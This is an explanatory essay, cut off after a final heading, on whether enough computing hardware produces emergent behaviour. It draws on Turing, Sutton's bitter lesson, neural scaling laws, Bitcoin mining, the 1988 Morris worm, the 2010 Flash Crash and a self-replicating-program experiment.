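# Does enough computing hardware running software produce interesting behaviour on its own?

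## The claim, where it came from and how it can be tested

Emergence from scale is the idea that a large enough computer, or network of computers, will start to do organised things that nobody programmed it to do. Versions of the idea go back to 1950. It became much more widely known in the 2020s, when companies built larger and larger language models (programs that predict and produce text) and saw the larger ones do things that the smaller ones could not.

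People who state the claim usually add that the machine must run "suitable" software, and most of the disagreement is about what counts as suitable. On the hardware-alone reading, almost any software will show new behaviour on enough hardware. On the method reading, only software that learns, searches or evolves will show new behaviour as hardware grows. On the conditions reading, even this kind of software needs the right data, goal or environment, and extra hardware achieves little without them.

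One enormous machine that does only what its programmers specified refutes the hardware-alone reading but is not evidence against the method reading. Evidence against that reading would have to come from a program that learns or searches on a very large scale and still finds nothing, because there was nothing to find given its data or its goal.

"Large enough" also needs a definition. Compute is the number of elementary operations a computer performs on a task, so it depends on how much hardware runs and for how long. Scale is a looser word for the size of a computation, which we can measure by compute, memory, model size, amount of data or number of interacting programs. These can grow separately, and a claim about one need not hold for another.

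### From the atomic pile to the bitter lesson

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed Ada Lovelace's objection, made a century earlier, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He compared such a machine to a piano string, which sounds when the hammer strikes and then falls quiet. He also compared it to a small atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, in which an entering neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is above a critical size, the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, because an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

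Simple arithmetic shows why the picture has a threshold. Suppose each idea produces r further ideas on average. If r is below one, a single idea leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − r) ideas, including itself. That total is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. At r = 1 the formula breaks down and the expected total has no limit. Near that point, a small change in r greatly changes the expected total, even though each idea still produces others in the same way.

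A pile becomes critical because of its size, but Turing did not use the comparison to argue for hardware. He also said that he did not offer the pile passage as a convincing argument. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in written conversation, and he thought it probably did not have to run faster than the machines of 1950. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, could finish the program in fifty years. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed a simple "child machine" that a teacher would educate with rewards, punishments and instructions. This is close to the conditions reading, since the machine has to learn and somebody has to teach it.

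The slogan for this claim is the title of a 1972 paper by the physicist Philip Anderson, *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out what large collections of particles will do. His simplest example was a series of molecules that all obey the same laws. Ammonia, a small pyramid of four atoms, turns inside out about thirty billion times a second, because a quantum effect lets the nitrogen atom pass through the triangle of hydrogens. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and inverts at a tenth of the rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, nobody had observed inversion at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of some forty atoms never inverts, so left-handed and right-handed sugars remain distinct. Physicists also had every law they needed to explain superconductivity,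 the flow of current without resistance in some cold metals, thirty years before they could explain it.

This is good evidence that growth in size can produce a new kind of behaviour, and that the behaviour can be hard to predict even when the parts are known. It gives no reason to expect that growth always produces one. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) notes that a bulk sample of niobium superconducts but a few atoms do not. Nobody has observed superconductivity in gold, however large the sample, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of atom as well as the number.

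In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer Daniel Hillis (1988) applied the idea to machines and stated the hardware-alone reading plainly. On this reading, if intelligence arose from neurons as snowflakes arise from water molecules, an engineer could connect a large enough network of artificial neurons and it would "spontaneously begin to think". Hillis saw that the idea appealed to people because it promised that they could build intelligence without understanding it. He rejected it as a plan because, without that understanding, they would not know how to connect the network, why any particular network should work, or what to change when it failed.

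Hillis guessed that a humanlike machine would need about a billion bits of storage, give or take a factor of a hundred, and would have to read its memory at about a hundred billion bits a second. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 65,536 processors which he had designed, could already do that. If his estimates were roughly right, something other than size was missing in 1988. He expected an emergent system to be at best a substrate for thought, and thought people would have to teach it human knowledge somewhat as they teach a child.

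The phrase about networks that "wake up" comes from Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed several routes to superhuman intelligence. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might become a single intelligent entity. The users matter because a network that includes millions of people already contains a good deal of intelligence. He based his forecast (between 2005 and 2030) largely on the steady improvement of hardware, but he expected many false starts in software and thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had gone well past the power of the brain. He also doubted that speed alone was worth much. He thought a dog's mind running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years would not arrive at any human insight, though it might if someone rewired it first.

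In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation" are ultimately more effective than methods that build in expert knowledge. In chess, a program that searched enormous numbers of positions beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods had outperformed hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving indefinitely with more compute.

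Sutton is stating the method reading, and he has strong evidence for it, but that evidence doesn't distinguish it from the conditions reading. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so a program that searches or plays itself already has a perfect goal, and the speech systems learned from large collections of data. Sutton was comparing ways of using compute on problems that people had already set, and didn't address what happens when nobody sets one.

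### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, published *One Half a Manifesto* on the website Edge in 2000. In it he attacked the belief that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power a given sum buys, improves the quality of what computers do as well as the quantity. He complained that software had hardly improved while processors had become much faster. About 1990, his laptop took an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later, the same job ran overnight on a far faster laptop.

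Part of the explanation is mathematical. Lanier pointed out that for many tasks the work grows faster than the data. For instance, a program that compares every file with every other does about a hundred times the work when there are ten times as many files. The rest of the explanation is how people build software. Large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to remove, and their parts depend on each other so exactly that one small fault can stop the whole program.

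Lanier also considered a version of the claim in which a neural network running on an ordinary computer grows, thanks to Moore's law, until it has a flash of insight and rewrites its own operating system. He replied that in every known example "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". Germs, for example, evolve resistance to a drug within years, but they do not turn into owls. In *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, Lanier (2001) used the term "cartoon computer" for the mistaken picture of a computer that only has to become fast for everything to start working.

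This is a strong objection to the hardware-alone reading, and daily experience with computers supports it, but it is weaker against the method reading. Lanier himself gave the reason in a later essay, *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality* (2003). He blamed the trouble on programs that demand perfect agreement between their parts, and recommended programs that recognise patterns, tolerate errors and improve their guesses through feedback. Neural networks are roughly that kind of program, and researchers can measure how much they improve with more hardware.

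### What more compute buys: loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess about the next word. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions or more of them. The parameters start out random. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. Programmers specify how the network learns from data but not how it should produce its results, according to an explainer on emergence in language models by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

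Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and lower is better. For language models it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, averaged over a long text. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.30.

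A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They counted compute at about six operations per parameter for each training token, so a model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 33 hours. Their law for compute, which assumes that the model has the best size for the budget and enough data, is a power law:

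L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant from the fit. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the right token a probability of about one in twenty. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.67, a hundred times to 2.38 and a thousand times to 2.12. At 2.12, the probability is about one in eight. The loss falls dependably as compute grows, but halving it would take about a million times the compute.

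Researchers have since amended the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form now as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where A and α come from the fit and L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is never wholly predictable. The book treats the law as a local summary of experiments, with slopes that differ between regimes, rather than as a universal theorem. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) supports this view. A single exponent fitted to its training runs was 0.044, close to the older value, but a more flexible fit showed loss falling more steeply at small scale (0.115) than at large scale (0.032).

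Kaplan and colleagues found that enlarging the model while keeping the data fixed, or the reverse, gave diminishing returns; a model eight times as large needed about five times the data to avoid a penalty. So the supply of text limits the gains from using more hardware to train a bigger model. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes experiments that included networks trained to predict random walks, which are paths that move by chance from point to point across a graph. The networks' loss followed a power law nearly as well as the loss on human language does, and sometimes better. A smooth scaling curve therefore doesn't show that anything interesting is happening. The same method, with the same kind of curve, can produce a model of English or a model of random walks, depending on the data.

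### Unprogrammed, sudden, unpredicted

People use the word "emergence" for several properties that need not occur together. In the sense that fits all the cases from snowflakes to language models, emergent behaviour is organised behaviour of a whole system that no one wrote into its parts, whether it appears gradually or suddenly. McKenzie likewise defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and treats suddenness and unpredictability as separate.

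In physics, abrupt changes and new states of matter don't always occur together. Water's density drops abruptly when it boils, yet McKenzie sees no difference in kind between the liquid and the gas, because raising the pressure and temperature allows a path from one to the other without a jump. Glass is a new state of matter, but it forms smoothly as the melt cools. New states aren't always surprising either. Superconductivity was, but theorists predicted Bose–Einstein condensation in thin gases, where very cold atoms act in unison, before anyone produced it.

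Computer programs show the same variety. Turing described a short program he had written for the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one. Outsiders could not predict the output, but nothing about the program was emergent, since Turing had written all of it. Hillis had the opposite experience with a simulation that evolved programs for sorting numbers. Nobody wrote those programs, and he could not explain in detail how they worked, but he had set out to get them and was not surprised when he did.

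"Unpredictable" can mean that no one could calculate the behaviour from the parts alone, that no one happened to foresee it, or that the system is chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a large one later. Turing's program fits none of these meanings, because it was unpredictable only to people who could not see the code, and anyone who had the code could have worked out the answers.

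The confusion gets worse with language models, because researchers use "emergent" in both a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, as CSET observes, every ability of a trained network is emergent, since people design only its structure and training procedure. The narrow sense covers only abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Many writers add that the ability must appear suddenly and without warning, but there is dispute over whether such jumps are real or a product of how researchers score the tests.

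How long a system runs unattended is not evidence of whether it does anything new. A timer can switch a lamp on at dusk for twenty years without its behaviour changing. AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, may also work for hours without a person approving each step. Much of their ability to keep going comes from ordinary code that somebody wrote. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", a program that calls the model, passes its commands to other tools, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle until the task is done. What the model does inside that loop may still be new. A long run uses more compute than a short one, so it is fair to ask whether the tenth hour brings any kind of behaviour that the first did not.

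### Four questions for any case

"More computing" can mean more machines, a longer run, a larger model, more data or more interacting programs. In the sorting experiment, Hillis ran a population of hundreds of thousands of programs for tens of thousands of generations.

A test of the claim should keep the method fixed while the hardware improves. If both improve, the result does not show which one produced the behaviour. Hillis used the same rules throughout. Programs that survived combined their code to produce offspring, with an occasional random change.

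Anyone who claims that interesting behaviour appeared has to name a behaviour that someone can check, and say whether people wrote it in, whether it came suddenly and whether anyone expected it. For example, someone can check whether a system produced efficient sorting programs, but not whether it "woke up".

The three readings differ on what else was needed. On the hardware-alone reading, nothing else should have been needed, and on the method reading, only a program that learns, searches or evolves. In the sorting experiment, a program's chance of survival depended on how accurately and efficiently it sorted, a test Hillis had chosen. Without that test, the same population on the same machine could have run for just as many generations with nothing to favour a program that sorts over one that does not.

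## Ordinary software on many machines: Bitcoin mining, the Morris worm and the 2010 Flash Crash

Hillis's sorting programs changed from generation to generation, and the bad sorters were discarded. Most software, by contrast, follows the same instructions for as long as it runs, which makes it a good test of the hardware-alone reading. Bitcoin mining, the Morris worm of 1988 and the automated trading behind the 2010 Flash Crash are three examples. None of these programs learned, as far as anyone knows, and they ran on many machines with nobody approving each step.

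### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose record of payments is kept on thousands of computers instead of at a bank. About every ten minutes, a participant called a miner adds a block of new payments to the record and earns some bitcoins. Miners compete to add the next block by guessing. A miner's machine takes a short header, which contains a fingerprint of the previous block, a fingerprint of the new payments, the time and a number the miner can choose freely. It runs the header twice through a fixed scrambling function called SHA-256, which produces a number between zero and 2²⁵⁶. If that number is below a target, the miner wins the block. Otherwise, the machine changes the free number and tries again. Each attempt is called a hash.

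The target depends on a quantity called the difficulty, and finding a block takes on average the difficulty times 2³² hashes. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the difficulty rose from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026. That gives

145.09 × 10¹² × 2³² ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ hashes per block.

At one block every 600 seconds, the network makes about 1.04 × 10²¹ hashes a second, or 9 × 10²⁵ a day. Nobody counts the hashes directly, so published rates are estimates based on how fast blocks arrive. These estimates agree fairly well. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026) put the seven-day rate above one zettahash (10²¹ hashes) a second in the week to 22 October, and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) gave a slightly higher 30-day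 average later that month.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a large language model released in 2025. If each hash counts as one operation, a day of mining is about a fifth of that. If the few thousand smaller steps in each hash are counted instead, a day of mining is several hundred times the training run. The operations aren't equivalent under either count, because training mostly multiplies and adds numbers with fractional parts, while hashing adds and shuffles whole numbers. The chips that do nearly all the mining also have SHA-256 built into their circuits and can do nothing else. Still, Bitcoin mining is one of the largest computations anyone has run.

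Bitcoin mining has produced no new behaviour because of how its task works. SHA-256 gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs, so a near miss doesn't help a miner choose what to try next. Every attempt has the same chance of success, about one in 6.2 × 10²³, so a miner who has failed for a year has the same expected wait as one who started this morning with the same equipment. After a failed attempt, the machine keeps only its place in the list of numbers to try, and finding a block doesn't change the program.

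Adding hardware speeds up block production only briefly. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software checks how long they took and resets the difficulty to bring the average back to ten minutes per block. A block now takes about 145 trillion times as many attempts as it did when the network started in 2009, but blocks still arrive about every ten minutes. The extra computation makes the record more secure, because anyone who wanted to rewrite it would have to redo the work.

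The first miners used ordinary personal computers, and a zettahash a second from ordinary processors would consist of the same independent attempts as it does from chips that can only hash. The example therefore applies even if such chips are hardly computers in the sense the claim intends.

Mining is also a search, and Sutton named search as one of the two methods that keep improving with compute. More attempts do find a winning number sooner, but mining never finds anything else, because only a hash below the target counts as success. So Bitcoin is strong evidence against the hardware-alone reading, and it's also a problem for anyone who holds the method reading without asking what the search is for.

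Miners affect each other a little. When one finds a block, the others start on the next, and when many add machines, the difficulty rises for everyone. BTC Mining Markets calculated that the November adjustment cut the earnings from a given amount of hashing power by 7.08%. Owners react to such changes, and EconoTimes reported that some were shifting resources to AI data centres. But people make these decisions, not the mining program, which just keeps hashing.

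### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began to copy itself from computer to computer across the internet. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, a Purdue University report, classed it as a worm, which runs on its own, rather than a virus, which has to attach itself to another program. It broke into machines through flaws in the utility programs of some versions of the Unix operating system, and from each machine it tried to get into others. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford later called it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

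All of this was in the code, but Morris had not planned the effect on the machines. System administrators who came to work on 3 November found dozens or hundreds of unexplained processes running, and new ones appeared faster than they could stop them. Restarting a computer helped for a few minutes before it was overloaded again.

According to the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, he intended the worm to spread widely while using little of each machine's time, so that nobody would notice it. To avoid running several copies on one machine, each new copy checked whether another was already running. But Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by making them report a copy that wasn't there, so he programmed the new copy to install itself anyway about one time in seven. He underestimated how often copies would arrive at machines that already had one.

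The exception removed the only limit on the total number of copies, though it looks like a minor precaution on any one machine. Suppose every machine already has one copy, each copy reaches another machine every ten minutes, and one arrival in seven stays. The number of copies then grows by a seventh every ten minutes, because the new copies also send out copies. There are about 25 per machine after four hours and about 600 after eight. If only one arrival in seventy stayed, there would be about two per machine after eight hours, but growth would still be exponential and would reach the same numbers later. Without any exception, the number would stay at one per machine. The ten-minute interval is invented, and in practice overloaded machines would have slowed the copying.

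The overload also made the worm harder to stop. When Morris saw how fast it was multiplying, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message with instructions for killing it. According to the court, the message arrived too late to help because the network was clogged.

The worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later wrote that he was present when people arrived at this figure. Someone guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected ten per cent of them. The figure was also hard to check afterwards, because the worm ran in memory and deleted its files, and a restart removed most traces of it. Spafford wrote more cautiously of "thousands of machines" and of disruption that lasted many days.

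### The Flash Crash, step by step

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of it in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, note that no news about the economy or the companies could explain the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 within four minutes, and somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple.

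*Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the official account of the crash. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released it in September 2010. According to the report, the crash began in the market for the E-mini, an electronically traded contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was then worth about $55,000.

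At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had sold as many contracts in one day before, but it had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about twenty minutes.

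The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long, and arbitrageurs, who exploit price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares, or a fund that follows the same index, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had as much as they wanted and began to sell as well. With few other buyers left, they traded largely with each other, which the staff compared to a game of hot potato. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

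The selling program's rule counted all trading volume, whether buyers kept the contracts or traders passed them back and forth. Because the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume, it sold more contracts as trading increased.

The arithmetic of this loop has the same form as Turing's for ideas. If other traders resell each contract from the program m times, one sale adds 1 + m contracts to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × (1 + m) more contracts in the next minute. With m = 4 this ratio is 0.45, and total volume settles at 1.8 times what it would be without the loop. Just above m = 10 the ratio passes one and the volume grows without limit. The real value of m was probably well below that. Even if everything the high-frequency traders exchanged in those fourteen seconds had come from the big seller, the ratio would have been only about 0.6. On that rough estimate, the volume rule made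 the selling faster, perhaps more than twice as fast, but could not by itself have made it grow without limit. Another loop must have contributed to the fall in prices, in which falling prices drove buyers out of the market and their absence made prices fall further.

By 2:45:28 the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had fallen more than 5% since 2:41. Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then rose.

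Individual shares kept falling for a while because many firms had switched off their trading programs or stopped offering to buy. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The prices of one cent and $100,000 were mostly placeholders, entered by firms that had to quote some price but did not want to trade. The exchanges' computers matched orders against these quotes when no others were left.

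### The dispute over the cause

The large order looks too small to explain the fall. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, told the US Senate's banking committee that traders exchanged 5.7 million E-mini contracts that day. The order was for 75,000, a little over 1% of that total. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, calculated how far an order of this size should move the price. The conventional view predicts a fall of 0.03%, because it assumes that selling 1% of a market's total value lowers the price by about 1%. Their own model predicts 0.61%, because index futures trade much faster than a single share and a day's volume therefore represents far more decisions. The price fell 5.12%. They suggest that the speed of the selling magnified the effect. This fits the comparison with the company's earlier five-hour sale, although the market was also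 calmer then.

The timing raises another doubt, because if the program had sold 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, it sold the other 40,000 afterwards, while the price was rising. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more weight on a breakdown of arbitrage between markets. Yueshen explains in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge summary of that work, that prices for the same thing in different markets drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. Without arbitrageurs, someone who sells in one market can reach only the buyers in that market. At the worst moment, E-minis were on sale for over 1% less than buyers were offering for the equivalent fund. Yueshen estimates that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and calls the seller a victim of the crash. Menkveld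 and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive, and their explanation leaves open why arbitrage broke down.

Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on that day and the three days before. Among the accounts that traded constantly and held little, they took the 16 most active and measured how their holdings moved with the price each second. They found little evidence that this pattern changed while prices were falling. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, either on calm days or on 6 May, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. The slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, did change their pattern.

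So the fastest programs seem to have traded as they always did, but in a market where this had different results. They did some harm, since they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause and the price dropped further as they sold. The study agrees well with the staff report, partly because the staff had used an early version of the study.

In 2015 the American government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, so that other traders would think many people wanted to sell. This practice is known as spoofing. The CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) that he had admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash. His orders came to between $170 million and more than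 $200 million, or 20 to 29% of all the sell orders on the exchange's books. The 2010 investigation had missed this. James Moser, who oversaw the agency's report, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that his staff had all the orders but never looked for spoofing.

Sarao admitted in a settlement that he contributed to the imbalance, but not that the crash would not have happened without him. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full list of orders at one-millisecond intervals and found that imbalances among orders far from the current price, like most of Sarao's, had almost no effect on later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and found the staff report's explanation consistent with the data.

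They were less sure why it ended. Published prices for the index fund had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. These labels, rather than the five-second pause, may have brought buyers back, or the delays may only have been a symptom of heavy trading. Nobody can rerun the day to find out, and outsiders have never seen the code of most of the programs involved.

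The best-supported explanation of the Flash Crash is that a sell order, executed quickly and without regard to price, hit a market where traders were already nervous and the usual buyers could hold very little. It is still unclear how much the failure of arbitrage, the late data or Sarao's trading contributed. None of the serious explanations involves a program gaining an ability it didn't have that morning.

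### Feedback between programs

Bitcoin mining used by far the most computing of the three cases but produced the least new behaviour, and the difference in feedback explains why. In the worm and the crash, programs changed the conditions for other programs, which in turn changed conditions for the first. Each copy of the worm sent more copies to machines that already had one. The selling program in the crash measured trading volume that included other programs' reactions to its sales. A miner's failed hash has no effect on other miners or on the same miner's next hash. Bitcoin's one important feedback loop, the adjustment of difficulty, is slow, and its designer added it to keep the system steady.

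The amount of computer activity is also a poor predictor of crashes. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, the Chicago exchange's busiest day for messages up to the time of their study. Markets were nervous on both days and prices moved similarly over the hour in question, but 2011 had no sudden plunge and rebound. In their simulation of the crash, the danger depended on the ratio of fast traders to investors who trade on what they think shares are worth, so adding more of both in proportion would not necessarily raise the danger. A model and a single comparison day are limited evidence, but both suggest that the mix of programs mattered more than how much they were doing.

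Most of the parts worked during the Flash Crash, so "malfunction" isn't quite the right word for it. CME Group maintained that its markets had functioned properly, and the selling program followed its volume rule. The market as a whole failed at its purpose, which is to match buyers and sellers at sensible prices. The crash counts as emergent behaviour in the broad sense, because thousands of programs and people produced a fall and a recovery with a clear shape that nobody had specified. The Morris worm's overload is a weaker example, because it followed almost directly from one rule and anyone who did the arithmetic could have predicted it.

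Neither the Morris worm's overload nor the Flash Crash was a capability in the ordinary sense of something a system can do to achieve a goal. The overload spoiled Morris's plan to stay unnoticed, and the crash cost the seller perhaps $100 million or more.

Feedback between ordinary programs can also produce a useful result that no single program produces. On a normal day, arbitrage programs keep the prices of the E-mini, the index fund and hundreds of shares in line across a dozen exchanges. Each program only buys where something is cheap and sells where it is expensive, and the markets agree as a by-product. This is probably the best example in these cases of a useful unplanned result. But people wrote those programs to profit from price differences and replace the ones that lose money, so a good deal of selection happens outside the machines.

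The Morris worm's copies all carried the same instructions, so none could be better at spreading than another and pass the advantage on. The worm therefore could not improve, however many machines it reached. Self-copying code that arises by chance and copies itself with errors is different because its copies vary.

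## Random programs that begin to copy themselves

The Morris worm copied itself because Morris wrote it to do so. To test whether hardware alone is enough, it is better to start with random code, run a great deal of it and see whether anything organised appears. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues ran this test in *Computational Life* (2024). In many of their runs, programs appeared that wrote working copies of themselves into other memory, and these self-replicators took over the population.

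Earlier experiments mostly skipped this step. For Tierra, a simulation of evolving programs from around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray wrote the first replicator by hand. It was 80 instructions long, 48 of which only marked places in the code (Ray, 1995). According to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, one of its descendants needed just 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast, and parasites evolved too. Avida, a later system, gives programs extra running time if they do useful calculations, but experimenters usually start it with a hand-written ancestor as well. Even in Nils Barricelli's 1953 experiments, in which numbers spread along a row of 512 memory cells, the rules made the numbers copy (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*). These experiments are good evidence that copying with errors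 leads to new behaviour, but they don't show where the first copier could come from.

### The BFF experiment

The main experiment used a tiny programming language called BFF. A program is a row of 64 bytes, and each byte can have 256 values. Ten of these values are instructions, and the computer skips the rest. The instructions use two markers, called heads, that point to places in memory. Four instructions move a head one place left or right. Two add one to the byte under the first head or subtract one from it, and two copy a byte from one head's place to the other's. The last two are brackets, which repeat the instructions between them until the byte under the first head is zero.

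The team filled 131,072 programs with random bytes and called this population a soup. In each round, or epoch, the simulation drew random pairs of programs and joined each pair into a strip of 128 bytes. It ran the strip from its first byte until the program ended or had read 8,192 characters. Then it cut the strip in half and returned both halves to the soup. Instructions and data shared the same memory, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner while it ran. The usual setup also mutated bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024%. Nothing scored or rewarded the programs.

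One replicator from these runs copies itself with the loop `[{.>]`. Both heads start at position 0, the program's first byte. The `{` moves the second head one place left, which wraps it around to position 127, the end of the strip. The `.` copies the byte under the first head to that position. The `>` moves the first head one place right, and the `]` sends the computer back to the start of the loop. The next pass copies byte 1 to position 126, and so on. After 64 passes, the partner's half of the strip holds the whole program backward. This program reads the same in both directions, with `]>.{[` near its end, so the backward copy works as well as the original. When a later pairing puts the copy first, the copy overwrites its new partner in the same way.

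### How compression reveals a takeover

The team used file compression to check whether a soup of 131,072 programs was full of replicators, since there were too many programs to check by hand. Compression software shortens a file by finding repetition. Random bytes have none and stay at about eight bits per byte, while thousands of copies of one program shrink to almost nothing. A soup of only zeros would shrink just as much, so to tell the two apart, the team calculated how many bits per byte would be needed based on the frequencies of individual byte values alone, then subtracted the compressed size, also in bits per byte.

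A random soup scores 8 − 8 = 0 on this measure, and a soup of zeros scores 0 − 0 = 0. A soup of identical programs that use a good variety of bytes might score 5 − 0 = 5. The team named the measure high-order entropy and took a score of 1 as the sign of a takeover. It cannot detect a replicator that dies out before it spreads, a weakness that mattered later.

In one run the team also tagged every byte with its origin. The tags showed that the first replicator formed in epoch 2,354, when a single pairing combined pieces of two programs. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a different family of replicators eventually took over.

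### How often it happened

Replicators took over in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The team stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs, and replicators had taken over in only 3 of them. A few soups may have contained a replicator from the start, but most takeovers in the long runs must have had another origin.

A single replicator is also easily destroyed. When the team planted one in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. The replicator is the second program in half of its pairings, and the first program may destroy it. If replicators that arise by chance survive about as often as the planted one, the 3 takeovers suggest that at most about 14 of the 1,000 soups contained a replicator at the start.

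Random mutation was not necessary either. With mutation switched off and a fixed pattern of pairings, replicators still took over in about 50% of long runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

The experiment needed very little computing compared with the Bitcoin network. If every program takes part in every epoch, a long run involves about a billion pairings and at most nine trillion steps. The Bitcoin network computes nine trillion hashes in less than a hundred-millionth of a second. Unlike a failed hash, each BFF pairing changes the programs that run next.

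This is the best evidence so far for the hardware-alone reading, because the experimenters supplied no goal and no rule for survival or reproduction. But once a program copied itself with occasional errors, the soup had what evolution requires, so software that did not start as an evolutionary method became one.

### Languages with and without replicators

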